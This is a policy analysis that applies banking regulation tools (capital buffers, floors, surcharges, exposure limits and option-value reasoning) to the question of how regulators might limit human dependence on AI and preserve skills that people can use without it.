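The ECB and ESRB asked authorities in 30 European countries why they do or don't keep the countercyclical capital buffer rate above zero in normal times. Seventeen cited the difficulty of identifying cyclical risk, and 17 cited the need to activate the buffer in time. Fifteen wanted to build it up more gradually, and 15 wanted protection against a wider range of large shocks, such as wars and natural disasters. Only two cited their own tendency to act too late. Among the countries without such a rate, seven thought other tools were better suited, and Italy uses a separate systemic risk buffer.

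In November 2024 the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had a positive neutral rate or were introducing one. Their target rates ranged from 0.5% to 2%, and 11 had chosen 1%. ECB/ESRB counted 17 European countries, a partly different group that includes Denmark and Norway, where authorities build the buffer early without a fixed target. The two lists together name 21 jurisdictions. The Philippine central bank has since introduced a positive neutral buffer too (Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, 2026).

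Authorities can still add a cyclical part on top of the neutral rate. Hungary's central bank kept its rate at the neutral 1% in March because it judged cyclical risk to be low (MNB, 2026). The Czech Republic also has a neutral rate of 1%, but its central bank decided to raise its rate to 1.5% from July 2027, citing strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices (Jyotsna V, *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*).

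Herrera, Scalone and Pirovano (2024), in *The importance of being positive*, estimated the costs and benefits with an economic model in which households, firms and banks can all default. If banks have one year to build a buffer of 2.5%, GDP falls by up to 0.29%. If they start a year earlier with a positive neutral rate of 1%, the largest fall is 0.19%. If a banking shock hits after that first year, GDP falls by 1.1% with the early start and 1.5% without it. Whether the early start is worth the cost depends on how often such shocks occur, which the simulations don't estimate.

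### The leverage ratio and the output floor

The other two tools guard against mistakes in measuring risk. A bank's main capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, and many large banks calculate some of the weights with their own models. A bank needs less capital if its risk estimates are lower, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of mortgages, and its own model gives them an average risk weight of 10%. Its risk-weighted assets are then £10 billion, and an 8% capital requirement comes to £0.8 billion. A loss of 0.8% on the mortgages would use up all of that capital.

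Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from the regulator's standardised calculation. If that calculation uses a weight of 35%, the floor is £25.4 billion, and the bank needs about £2 billion of capital. The leverage ratio doesn't use risk weights. It requires capital of at least 3% of the bank's total exposures, here £3 billion, even if every model classifies the mortgages as safe.

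| Design | What it guards against | Can authorities release it in a downturn? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive neutral CCyB | Shocks that arrive before or without a visible credit boom | Yes |
| Leverage ratio | Risk weights that are too low, whoever calculated them | No, the minimum stays |
| Output floor | Banks' own models giving much lower risk than the standard method | No, the minimum stays |

A floor can also prevent a release from freeing any capital. If the bank above also had a CCyB of 2%, its risk-weighted requirement would be 10% of £25.4 billion, or £2.5 billion. Cutting the CCyB to zero would free no capital, because the leverage ratio would still require £3 billion.

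Either floor could be a model for a rule about AI, though only by analogy. A counterpart to the leverage ratio would make every firm in an industry do, say, 20% of its core tasks without AI, however reliable its systems are. A counterpart to the output floor would let firms assess their own staffing needs, subject to a minimum. If a standard formula called for 20 employees who could run a service by hand, and a firm estimated from its own exercise that eight were enough, it would still have to keep 15, which is 72.5% of 20, rounded up. This would limit the harm from optimistic self-assessment, which is likely if managers judge their staff by work done with AI.

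### Is 20% practice enough?

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han simulated requiring a minimum share of tasks to be done without AI. They set AI capability at 0.9, a level at which human capability collapses if nobody intervenes.

| Minimum share of tasks without AI (%) | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.218 |
| 20 | 0.305 |
| 30 | 0.418 |
| 40 | 0.528 |

The paper emphasises the 20% rule, which amounts to one AI-free day in a five-day week and leaves capability 92% higher than having no rule. But the simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and still lose more than half of it under this rule. They end up below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, which only the 40% rule reaches.

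The model's skill equation gives another way to check the 20% rule, which the paper doesn't report. If people delegate the other 80% of tasks, they forget on four times as many tasks as they practise. Leaving out the small constant that lets people relearn from nothing, capability settles where learning balances forgetting:

$$H\approx 1-\frac{4\beta}{\alpha}$$

The paper's estimates from the PISA school tests are 0.013 for the learning rate α and 0.004 for the forgetting rate β. With these values, the right-hand side is negative, so learning is slower than forgetting at every level of skill. With the small constant put back, capability settles at about 0.04, so the rule preserves almost no capability.

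This result is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.008 to 0.038. At the top of that range, with β unchanged, people would keep a capability of about 0.59. The equation also leaves out the simulations' assumption that AI can do only 70% of tasks. If the 20% rule applied only to those tasks, people would delegate 56% of all their work, and capability would settle at about 0.61, compared with 0.30 without the rule.

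The decline would also be very slow at these rates. Capability would take about 120 time units to fall from 0.64, the paper's figure for the average pupil in 2003, to 0.5. That is more than a century if a unit is a year. So a regulator can't use these estimates to judge whether a 20% minimum is adequate.

### What a cap on delegation would do

Huang and Vishnoi consider three ways to keep more people out of the low-skill outcome, none of which is a minimum requirement. In the first, people cut their delegation faster when they see that they do better than the AI. This widens the range of starting positions that lead to high skill. But their equations imply that it does nothing for beginners until they outperform the AI.

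The second adds a cost to each delegated task, which could come from a firm's own rule or a deliberate inconvenience. With an AI skill of 0.8, an added cost of 0.21 has the same effect on delegation as lowering the AI's skill to 0.5. With Δ = 2, delegation at the saddle, the tipping point between the two outcomes, rises from 11% to 33%.

In the third, a teacher penalises AI-made work when they detect it. For the same AI, the saddle rises to about 21% if the teacher detects half of the AI-made work and to 29% if they detect all of it. Even then, someone with no skill would do better by delegating, so the low-skill outcome remains possible.

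A cap on delegation can remove that outcome. The paper doesn't study caps, so the results below are calculations from its equations. Suppose nobody may delegate more than a share $c$ of their tasks. A person who is less skilled than the AI delegates the full share $c$, and their skill moves towards $(1-c)/(1-c+\Delta c)$, the level it would reach if delegation were fixed at $c$.

If this level is above the AI's skill, the person overtakes the AI on the way there, starts to delegate less by choice, and eventually reaches full skill. This happens whenever the cap is below the level of delegation at the saddle. With a looser cap, the person never catches up with the AI and stays at the level given by the formula, so the cap only limits the loss.

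The table shows where a person ends up if they start less skilled than the AI and always delegate as much as the cap allows until they overtake it. It uses Δ = 2 and expresses the cap as a minimum share of tasks done without AI. The average error covers the person's own tasks and the delegated ones.

| Minimum without AI (%) | Final skill, AI skill 0.5 | Average error, AI skill 0.5 | Final skill, AI skill 0.8 | Average error, AI skill 0.8 |
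|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 70 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A 70% minimum works against the weaker AI but not the stronger one, so a fixed minimum can stop working when AI improves. Even with the weaker AI, skill grows slowly under this minimum. Someone with a skill of 0.1 needs about 8.9 time units to reach 0.5, compared with 3.1 for someone who doesn't use AI.

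The entries with full skill assume that people delegate less once they do better than the AI. If a firm instead keeps delegating as much as the minimum allows to save money, a 70% minimum with an AI skill of 0.5 leaves people's skill at 0.54. This holds as long as the savings are worth more than about 0.04 of error.

### What the forgone output costs

The middle rows of the table are the most worrying for a regulator, because a moderate minimum can be worse for everyday output than either no minimum or a very strict one. With an AI skill of 0.8, requiring people to do at least 50% of the work leads to six times as much error as delegating everything, since people do their half badly.

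A minimum requirement may still be worthwhile if the AI sometimes fails. Suppose the stronger AI is unavailable 1% of the time, and people must then do all the work themselves. A 70% minimum is worthwhile only if an error during an outage matters at least 15 times as much as an ordinary one. For a 20% minimum, the ratio rises to about 71, because it leaves people with a skill of only 0.11, which is little help in an outage. These ratios depend on a value of Δ that nobody has measured, but they suggest reserving minimums for work where an outage could be disastrous, such as running a power grid.

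Park, Kim and Han estimate a smaller loss of output, about 20% on each AI-free day or 4% over a five-day week. Their own result for the 20% rule makes this hard to believe. If output is proportional to capability, a person with a capability of 0.305 produces only about a third as much alone as an AI at 0.9, so the loss is 66% on the AI-free day and 13% over the week. A floor reduces output much less if it starts while people still have their skills.

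The floor has another drawback if it covers tasks that people would do better to give up. In a two-skill version of the model in *The enrichment paradox*, people who put the time saved by AI into a second skill end up slightly more capable overall. A floor on every task would prevent this useful shift. However, the gain lasts only while AI is poor at the second skill, and people lose both skills once AI can do both.

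### Pilots and hand flying

Aviation has the closest thing to a minimum practice requirement. According to *The enrichment paradox*, the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued two safety alerts, the first in 2013, recommending that pilots fly by hand more often in quiet phases of cruise. The paper describes this as "effectively implementing a mandatory practice policy", but the alerts don't oblige pilots to practise.

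It isn't clear whether the advice preserved pilots' skills. The main simulator study the paper relies on appeared in 2014, only a year after the first alert. None of the results it reports compares airlines that followed the advice with airlines that didn't, which is the comparison a regulator would need.

Ordinary flying already includes a small accidental minimum of five to 15 minutes of hand flying, or about 4–13% of a two-hour flight. *The enrichment paradox* states that pilots kept their motor skills, but one of the two studies it cites for this, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, says in its title that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". So it is uncertain whether so little practice was enough even for the physical part of the job.

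Quiet cruise is a sensible time for pilots to fly by hand, because a mistake is unlikely to be dangerous. But they also have the least to diagnose or decide then, and diagnosing and deciding were the abilities they had lost.

### Token compliance

Firms with a quota to fill would also be tempted to practise on easy work. An insurer that had to settle 20% of its claims without AI could give its staff the simplest fifth. Staff could also ask an AI for the answer and type it in themselves. If the minimum is 70% but half of the supposedly unaided work secretly involves AI, the real minimum is 35%. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person who should have reached full skill then stays at about 0.21.

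Choosing the unaided cases at random would prevent firms from picking the easy ones. Regulators could also test skill directly with randomly assigned "probe" tasks done without AI, which Huang and Vishnoi suggest researchers use to estimate a person's skill. Regulators would have to choose the people as well as the tasks, or a firm could train a small team just to pass.

A quota also doesn't specify how the manual work is divided among staff. Suppose the insurer settles 1,000 claims a day, and a person can settle 15 by hand. It could meet a 20% minimum with 14 people who never use AI. They would stay skilled, but in an outage they could handle only about a fifth of the claims. Or it could have 67 people who each settle 15 claims a day, including three by hand. They could take on all 1,000 claims in an outage, but each would have far less practice, and with Δ = 2 their skill would level off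 at 0.11.

In this model, concentrating the practice preserves more total skill than spreading it when Δ is above 1, and less when Δ is below 1. A regulator would therefore need to know how quickly people forget a particular task before choosing, and would probably have to set a minimum number of capable people as well as a minimum share of work.

### Using a reserve without releasing it

An outage gives people who can work without AI practice, so using their skill doesn't deplete it the way losses deplete a bank's capital. In the simulations for *The enrichment paradox* with AI capability at 0.9, people ended with a capability of 0.127 when the AI never failed and 0.346 when it failed a quarter of the time. A firm in an outage should therefore put all of these people to work, while the requirement to keep them in reserve stays the same. Relaxing the requirement would only let the firm dismiss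 some of them.

If a rule required firms to keep 20 trained people on standby, a cautious manager might hesitate to assign them to urgent work in an outage, much as banks hesitate to use a buffer that is still in force. The regulator could avoid this problem by still counting them toward the 20 while they do that work.

Some staff might resign after weeks of exhausting work, leaving the firm below its minimum. Closing the firm would make the disruption worse. It could instead stay open under restrictions, like a bank that falls short of its buffer, and hand no further tasks to AI until it had trained replacements.

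Regulators could offer relief in other ways. An insurer working by hand will settle fewer claims, so a regulator could extend the deadlines for routine claims.

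## Permanent limits on structure, concentration and activities

A minimum amount of practice keeps some people in each firm able to work without AI, but it does not stop a whole industry from relying on one AI supplier or firms from giving AI decisions that a person should make. Bank regulators handle comparable problems with structural tools, which do not depend on signals from the credit cycle.

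Some of these tools are charges, which a firm can pay to keep a structure, and others are limits, which forbid the structure even if the firm is willing to pay.

### Charges and limits in banking

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation across the G20 countries, lists the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Each must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, depending on its importance. The 2026 list has 29 banks, as Gandel reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026), and JPMorgan has the highest surcharge, at 2.5%. BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise from 1.5% to 2% in January 2028. A bank with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €4 billion more capital to meet that increase.

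No bank is in the group with the 3.5% surcharge. Regulators try to keep that group empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further, according to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

EU countries also require extra capital from banks that are systemically important mainly at home, through the O-SII buffer. The ESRB's *Final report on the use of structural macroprudential instruments in the EU* (2017) counted about 200 such banks, which together held three-quarters of EU banking assets. It recommended setting the buffer so that banks have an incentive not to become more systemically important. At the time, a legal cap of 2% prevented some countries from setting the buffer high enough to cover the whole risk. The EU later raised the cap to 3%.

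The systemic risk buffer covers long-term risks that don't come from any single bank. If half of a country's bank lending went to one industry, for example, the authority could require extra capital against those loans in good times and bad.

Charges and limits differ in what triggers them and in what they change:

| Tool | Trigger | Size | Behaviour it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge for global banks | A high score for systemic importance | 1–3.5% of risk-weighted assets | Growth, complexity and cross-border business | Charge |
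| EU systemic risk buffer | A long-term risk that the authority identifies | The authority's choice, with EU approval for high rates | Lending that adds to the risk | Charge |
| Large-exposure limit | Lending to one borrower or connected group | At most 25% of a bank's core (Tier 1) capital, or 15% between global banks | Concentration on one borrower | Limit |
| UK ring-fencing | Retail deposits above £35 billion | Legal separation of retail banking from most trading | Funding risky trading with household deposits | Limit |
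| US Volcker Rule | Having insured deposits, with an exemption for small banks | A ban on short-term trading for the bank's own profit, with exceptions | Speculation by banks | Limit |

Like floors, these tools avoid the worst errors of a gap rule. But a regulator still has to decide what to compare a bank with, and a poor choice can bring those errors back.

### Measuring importance

The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the scores at which each surcharge begins. To calculate a bank's score, it uses 13 indicators, such as total exposures and cross-border lending. It divides the bank's amount on each indicator by the total for a large sample of banks:

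$$\text{score}=10{,}000\times\sum_k w_k\,\frac{x_k}{X_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the bank's amount on indicator $k$, $X_k$ is the sample total and $w_k$ is the indicator's weight. A bank with 2.4% of the total on every indicator scores 240 and faces a surcharge of 1.5%.

FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) explains that the Committee updates the totals every year. If every bank in the sample doubles in size, our bank still has 2.4% of the total and still scores 240. The system could therefore become larger and more fragile without raising any bank's surcharge.

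A charge on AI use would have the same weakness if it relied on shares like these. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size each let AI read 20% of their scans, and later 90%. Each hospital accounts for a tenth of the industry's AI use at both dates, so none of them pays more.

The United States also calculates a second score, with fixed coefficients instead of yearly totals, and applies whichever surcharge is higher. Under this method, a billion dollars of a given activity adds the same number of points every year, so a bank's growth raises its score even if its rivals grow just as fast. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that by December 2026, six American banks faced higher domestic surcharges, and the gap between American and Basel surcharges was the widest on record.

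Banks object that this punishes them for ordinary economic growth. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by a lobby group for large banks, argue that American surcharges rose because the economy grew, even though the banks had not become more systemically important. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting the coefficients every year for economic growth and inflation. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that on 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalise the new framework.

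*Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* calculates that yearly adjustments since 2015 would have cut the coefficients by 39.4% by 2025. A bank could then have grown by 65% over the decade without raising its score on the affected indicators, since 1/(1 − 0.394) is about 1.65.

It is reasonable to adjust dollar thresholds for banks somewhat, because they get stricter as prices rise. A threshold set as a share of tasks doesn't need this adjustment, since 60% means the same in any year. A regulator who raised a delegation threshold in line with average AI use would recreate the gap rule.

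### What banks did in response

The yearly lists can't show whether surcharges made large banks smaller. A bank's score falls whenever the bank grows more slowly than the others, even if it grows a lot. The Japanese bank MUFG moved down a group in 2026. Portfolio.hu reports that the FSB attributes most of that year's score changes to changes in banks' activities. Banks could have made those changes to avoid the surcharge or for other reasons.

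The evidence from loan data is clearer. In *GSIB surcharges and bank lending* (2021), Favara, Ivanov and Rezende found that American banks with higher surcharges cut their lending to firms relative to other banks. The firms borrowed from those other banks instead, so their total borrowing hardly changed. The surcharge therefore worked if its purpose was to make the economy less reliant on a few giant banks, but not if its purpose was to reduce borrowing. A regulator of AI would likewise have to be clear about whether it wants to reduce reliance on one supplier or reliance on AI.

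Banks also act to lower their scores. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year, when those activities counted towards their surcharges. Banks with more to gain from a lower score reduced them more.

Two of the Federal Reserve's proposed changes would make this less rewarding. The first would average some indicators over time, which RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) describes as a way to reduce "temporary measurement distortions". The second would set surcharges in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then save $1 billion of capital by slipping just below a threshold, rather than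 $5 billion. A charge on AI use would need similar protection, or firms could bring in temporary staff for the week when their use is measured.

Activity can also move to lenders outside the rules. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek found that when the British regulator tightened capital requirements for a group of banks, those banks lent less, but British branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, lent more. This offset about a third of the reduction.

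American mortgage lending moved further away from banks, as lenders that take no deposits nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) attributed about 60% of that growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to better technology. That regulation covered much more than structural buffers, so the estimate doesn't show how much lending a surcharge alone would drive out of banks. The ESRB acknowledged in 2017 that authorities had little experience of evaluating how well structural buffers work.

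A limit on AI could leak in the same way. If a bank had to use human loan officers but an online lender did not, borrowers would move to the online lender. The bank could also buy credit scores from a company that used AI to produce them. A rule would be harder to avoid if it applied to every decision about a loan, whichever company made it.

### Charging for AI use or forbidding it

Suppose an insurer pays €40 for a person to settle a claim and €5 for an AI to do it. A €20 charge on each claim AI settles leaves AI €15 cheaper, so the insurer pays the charge and still delegates every claim to AI. A €36 charge makes the person cheaper, so the insurer stops using AI for these claims. If AI's savings vary by claim, a charge between these values would leave the insurer using both people and AI, but the regulator would need to know the savings to predict how many claims people would settle.

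A limit fixes the amount of delegation directly. If the regulator requires people to settle 30% of claims, they settle 30%, whether AI costs €5 or €1. The disadvantage is that a limit treats all insurers alike, even if one could give up AI cheaply and another would be ruined by doing so. A charge is therefore better when some delegation is harmful but nobody knows the right amount, while a limit suits cases where passing a certain point would be very hard to reverse.

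Kulveit and colleagues propose restrictions on what AI may decide, own or trade, and a progressive tax on AI revenue that would also pay for human participation in important sectors.

A regulator could adapt the large-exposure rule to AI by forbidding a firm to run more than 25% of its critical tasks on one supplier's models. One supplier's failure would then stop at most a quarter of those tasks, but the firm could still hand all of them to AI by using four suppliers. If all four suppliers built their products on the same underlying model, a single failure could also stop more than a quarter of the tasks. Limiting dependence on AI itself therefore also requires keeping some human capacity.

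### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Since 2018 the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the agency's score.

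A 2026 California measure deals with firing decisions that AI makes alone. If a rule of this kind requires only some human involvement, an employer can comply by having a manager approve each recommendation. The worker can then hold someone responsible for an unfair decision. But a manager who approves 200 recommendations a year without investigating any of them gets little practice in judging people's work. The rule would limit dependence on AI only if the manager had to reach a view, in at least some cases, before seeing the AI's recommendation.

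The EU AI Act requires more of the people involved. Systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

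These duties preserve some skill, but not necessarily enough to replace the AI. A bank employee may know enough to notice a strange credit score and stop the system, yet be unable to assess the day's 500 applications by hand. The oversight duties therefore mainly assign responsibility, although the competence requirement could limit dependence if supervisors tested how well staff work without the AI.

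Restrictions on AI ownership would have even less effect on everyday dependence. AI systems generally can't own property because the law does not treat them as persons. Idaho and Utah have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. But a company with human shareholders can let AI manage everything it owns. Banning AI from certain markets would have a larger effect, because people would have to make the trades themselves.

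Financial regulation comes closest to requiring that firms be able to reverse their dependence on a technology. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. The firms must test these plans and prepare to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house.

Requiring a bank to have an exit plan limits its dependence on a particular supplier. The bank could meet this requirement by switching from one AI supplier to another over a weekend, even if none of its staff could do the work. Regulators could make the exit plan protect against dependence on AI as well by requiring the bank to show that people can run a few essential functions without AI.

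### The ESRB committee's view of AI in finance

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (December 2025) for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee. They consider existing regulatory tools "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient as AI spreads, provided that authorities recalibrate them.

Banks may need more capital against operational failures because AI makes cyberattacks more frequent and sophisticated. They may also need more cash-like assets because depositors may withdraw their money faster. Exchanges may need to halt trading more often. Supervisors could also require extra capital from a bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently.

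The report connects 11 existing features of AI to familiar sources of systemic risk. One is overreliance. Good performance in normal times can lead people to trust AI too much, including on tasks beyond its abilities. Another is concentration. A few suppliers could become single points of failure, and a bank may find it expensive to switch.

Cecchetti and colleagues list complete reliance on AI separately, as a feature that may never materialise. If it did, AI suppliers' preferences would determine how much risk the financial system takes and how far its parts depend on each other. Those preferences need not match what is best for society.

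The positive finding extrapolates from developments up to autumn 2025, and a footnote warns that later changes in AI could require "an entirely new regulatory approach". The same part of the report says that supplier concentration and the use of similar models by many institutions may already call for fundamental changes beyond the current framework for banks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing tools are sufficient. The most sensible reading is that these tools can handle larger or faster versions of known financial risks, but not every risk created by relying on a few AI suppliers.

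Financial authorities also have limited power over those suppliers, most of which are outside the EU and none of which are banks. Cecchetti and colleagues note that DORA aims to keep critical suppliers running and does not consider the systemic risks they create. They suggest that rules could make suppliers bear part of the losses from AI failures and require institutions using AI to show that they understand the risks. The second suggestion resembles existing checks on whether bank managers are fit for their jobs. It could preserve some human expertise, depending on whether staff had only to explain the AI's work or also to do it themselves.

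The report gives outright bans a smaller role. It describes limits on certain uses of AI, which consumer protection law might impose for other reasons, as an indirect way to reduce excessive trust and connections between institutions. But these laws protect individuals, so the report describes them as insufficient against most systemic risks.

This assessment is compatible with the gradual disempowerment argument, because a financial system could be resilient in the committee's sense while people had very little influence over it. More capital could help a bank survive an expensive AI error and still leave it no more able to work without AI.

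### Are limits on AI only stopgaps?

Kulveit and colleagues expect their own proposed limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", though possibly important ones while people develop better solutions. They argue that limits usually mean giving up some of the value AI could provide, and the more value is lost, the more firms gain by evading the limits. Countries also have an incentive to abandon limits that others don't adopt. The most powerful economies might then be in the countries whose people have lost the most influence.

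The first incentive can be large. Suppose the insurer above settles a million claims a year and must have people handle 30% of them. Secretly giving those 300,000 claims to AI would save €35 each, or €10.5 million a year. If regulators catch such evasion only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed €105 million to make the evasion unprofitable.

Cheaper AI alone would not increase this incentive much. Even if AI became free, the saving would be €40 a claim, or €12 million. The incentive could grow much more if AI brought in new business, for example by settling claims in seconds when people take a week. Regulators can keep the incentive small by applying limits only to the tasks society most needs people to be able to do, which sacrifices less value and leaves fewer firms to inspect.

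In finance, reciprocity partly addresses competition between countries. When one country sets a buffer, other countries apply it to their own banks' lending there, as they already do with the CCyB. Reciprocity can cover the foreign branches that offset a third of Britain's tighter requirements, because each branch has a regulator in its home country.

EU authorities can choose whether to reciprocate another member state's systemic risk buffer. The ESRB argued in 2017 that every member state should have the buffer available, partly to make reciprocation easier, and that authorities should be able to aim it at specific exposures. A foreign authority can copy a rule about loans on French commercial property, for example, more easily than a general charge for a risky banking system. By the same logic, other countries could copy a limit on AI use in a specific decision more easily than a general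 cap on delegation.

Suppose France required insurers to have people settle 30% of French customers' claims. At the costs above, the average claim would cost €15.50 to settle instead of €5. If Ireland applied the same rule to Irish insurers' French customers, an Irish insurer could not undercut French ones by using only AI. French customers would pay more, but French insurers would not lose business by obeying the rule.

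Reciprocity can't help when the competition is abroad. A French manufacturer that had to keep human designers would still face rivals in Brazil that used only AI, and no authority would have a reason to protect it there. Reciprocity is even less suited to military power, where a country gains by refusing to copy its rival's limits. It also depends on identifying who provides a service and where. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the committee's report, points out that AI services are difficult to confine to one jurisdiction. Regulators would have more success with rules for the insurer or hospital using the AI, because these organisations have local customers and usually need a local licence.

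Banking also provides some evidence that a country can sustain a stricter rule than its competitors, at least when the cost is moderate. For about a decade, the United States has set higher capital surcharges for its largest banks than the Basel standard requires, and the gap reached a record in 2026, shortly before the planned reform. But a surcharge of a few percentage points adds only modestly to a bank's costs, whereas giving up AI could multiply the cost of a task several times.

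The stopgap objection is therefore weakest for decisions that have to be made locally, such as court judgments, welfare claims and the supervision of a country's own banks. A foreign court that uses AI can't take cases away from a domestic court that keeps human judges. Governments would still be tempted to use AI to save money, and no foreign regulator could help them resist.

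## How requirements should change over time when losses cannot be undone

A limit that suits today's AI may be too loose in five years, and a later government may weaken it. A regulator therefore has to decide how strict a rule should be at first and whether and how it should change over time. The rule can stay fixed, tighten on a published schedule, or tighten when a measured quantity crosses a set level.

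Cecchetti and colleagues want policies on AI in finance to evolve rapidly because AI changes fast. Adjusting a rule as evidence arrives works well if the rule starts too strict, since a government can relax it. But if it starts too loose and a profession disappears, tightening the rule won't bring the profession back.

### The value of keeping options open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the basic argument in 1974. Building on a wild valley destroys it permanently, but a valley left alone can still be built on later. If people will later learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has extra value, which economists call option value. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

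The same reasoning applies to a regulator deciding whether hospitals may hand all their scans to AI and stop training people to read them. In this invented example, full delegation saves €10 million over the five years before a review. After that, there is a 60% chance that the AI keeps working well and saves another €30 million, and a 40% chance that it has a serious fault and the lack of human readers costs €40 million. Everyone will know which is true by the time of the review.

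If the hospitals delegate now, the expected result in millions is

$$10 + 0.6\times 30 - 0.4\times 40 = 12$$

If they wait, they delegate only if the AI turns out to be sound, so they get

$$0.6\times 30 = 18$$

Waiting to delegate is worth €6 million more than delegating now, because it gives up €10 million of early savings but avoids an expected loss of €16 million. An analyst who compared delegating now only with never delegating would miss this and approve it, because it comes out €12 million ahead.

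Waiting is worthwhile only if the regulator learns something before the review. Otherwise, the hospitals lose the €10 million for no benefit. This is a serious problem with AI because some faults appear only in use. The regulator could let a tenth of the hospitals go ahead as a trial. If the trial is certain to reveal any fault, and costs and savings are proportional to the number of hospitals, the expected result is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 18, or €17.4 million.

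The answer in this example also depends on how much recovery would cost. If rebuilding the hospitals' staff cost €20 million, including the harm done in the meantime, the expected loss would be €8 million. That is less than the early savings, so the regulator should approve delegation at once.

### Regulation can be hard to undo too

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied option value to companies. A firm that can't resell a factory may do better to wait, even if it expects the factory to be profitable. Regulation can also force irreversible investments. If keeping human readers means spending €8 million on training centres, and the AI turns out to be sound, the money can't be recovered. This spending reduces the value of waiting from €18 million to €10 million, which makes delegating now the better choice.

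Pindyck later compared the two effects in environmental policy. Irreversible damage is a reason to act earlier than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would suggest, while the unrecoverable costs of a policy are a reason to act later, and which effect is larger depends on the case.

Restriction is not automatically the cautious choice, because delay can also cause permanent losses. If the AI detects cancers that people miss, some patients it could have saved will die while the regulator reviews it.

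In the hospital example, early action wins if

$$q\,p\,L > B + K$$

Here $p$ is the chance of the irreversible loss, $L$ is its size, and $q$ is the chance that waiting reveals the danger in time. $B$ is the benefit given up while waiting, and $K$ is the rule's unrecoverable cost.

The condition is easier to meet when keeping an option open costs little. Perhaps the regulator could preserve a core group of readers for €3 million, made up of €2 million in direct costs and €1 million in forgone savings. If that group were certain to prevent the €40 million loss, the rule would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault was above 7.5%.

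Nobody has good estimates of $p$ or $L$ for AI dependence, so the condition mainly shows what people disagree about. Kulveit and colleagues fear an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which makes $L$ enormous. But if $L$ has no limit, even a tiny probability justifies any restriction, so the condition can't help choose between rules.

### Climate risk as a precedent

Bank regulators have already had to deal with climate change, a risk that they don't expect to return to normal. It exposes banks to physical risk, such as floods that destroy a borrower's property, and to transition risk, such as a carbon tax that bankrupts a coal company. *Towards macroprudential frameworks for managing climate risk*, a joint ESRB and ECB report from 2023, describes physical risks as largely irreversible, unlike the losses in an ordinary downturn.

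The two institutions considered whether authorities should wait for better data. They concluded that past losses are a poor guide and that a precautionary approach would avoid acting too late. They accepted that this approach would more often flag a risk that never materialises than miss a real one. In *A macroprudential response to systemic climate risk*, Hiebert, head of systemic risk at the ECB, gives more weight to the danger of acting too early. Premature measures could be misplaced, and could cut off the loans that polluting industries need to become cleaner. Hiebert recommends a gradual approach that authorities can scale up.

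The ESRB report expresses doubt that a single indicator could guide a climate buffer as the credit gap guides the CCyB, because researchers would have to test it against past periods of climate-related distress, which are hard to identify. The report favors stress tests, which simulate the losses from an event that hasn't happened yet. AI regulators also lack a clear record of past distress. For them, the nearest equivalent of a stress test would be a planned outage in which staff work without the AI.

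The report sets out three ways to use the systemic risk buffer:

- A **general buffer** applies to all of a bank's lending. It is simple and strengthens every bank, but gives banks little reason to change what they lend for.
- A **sectoral buffer** applies only to the loans most exposed to climate risk. It makes those loans less attractive, but in principle covers only domestic lending.
- A **concentration buffer** applies to all the lending of banks whose exposure to climate risk is too concentrated. It rewards banks for diversifying.

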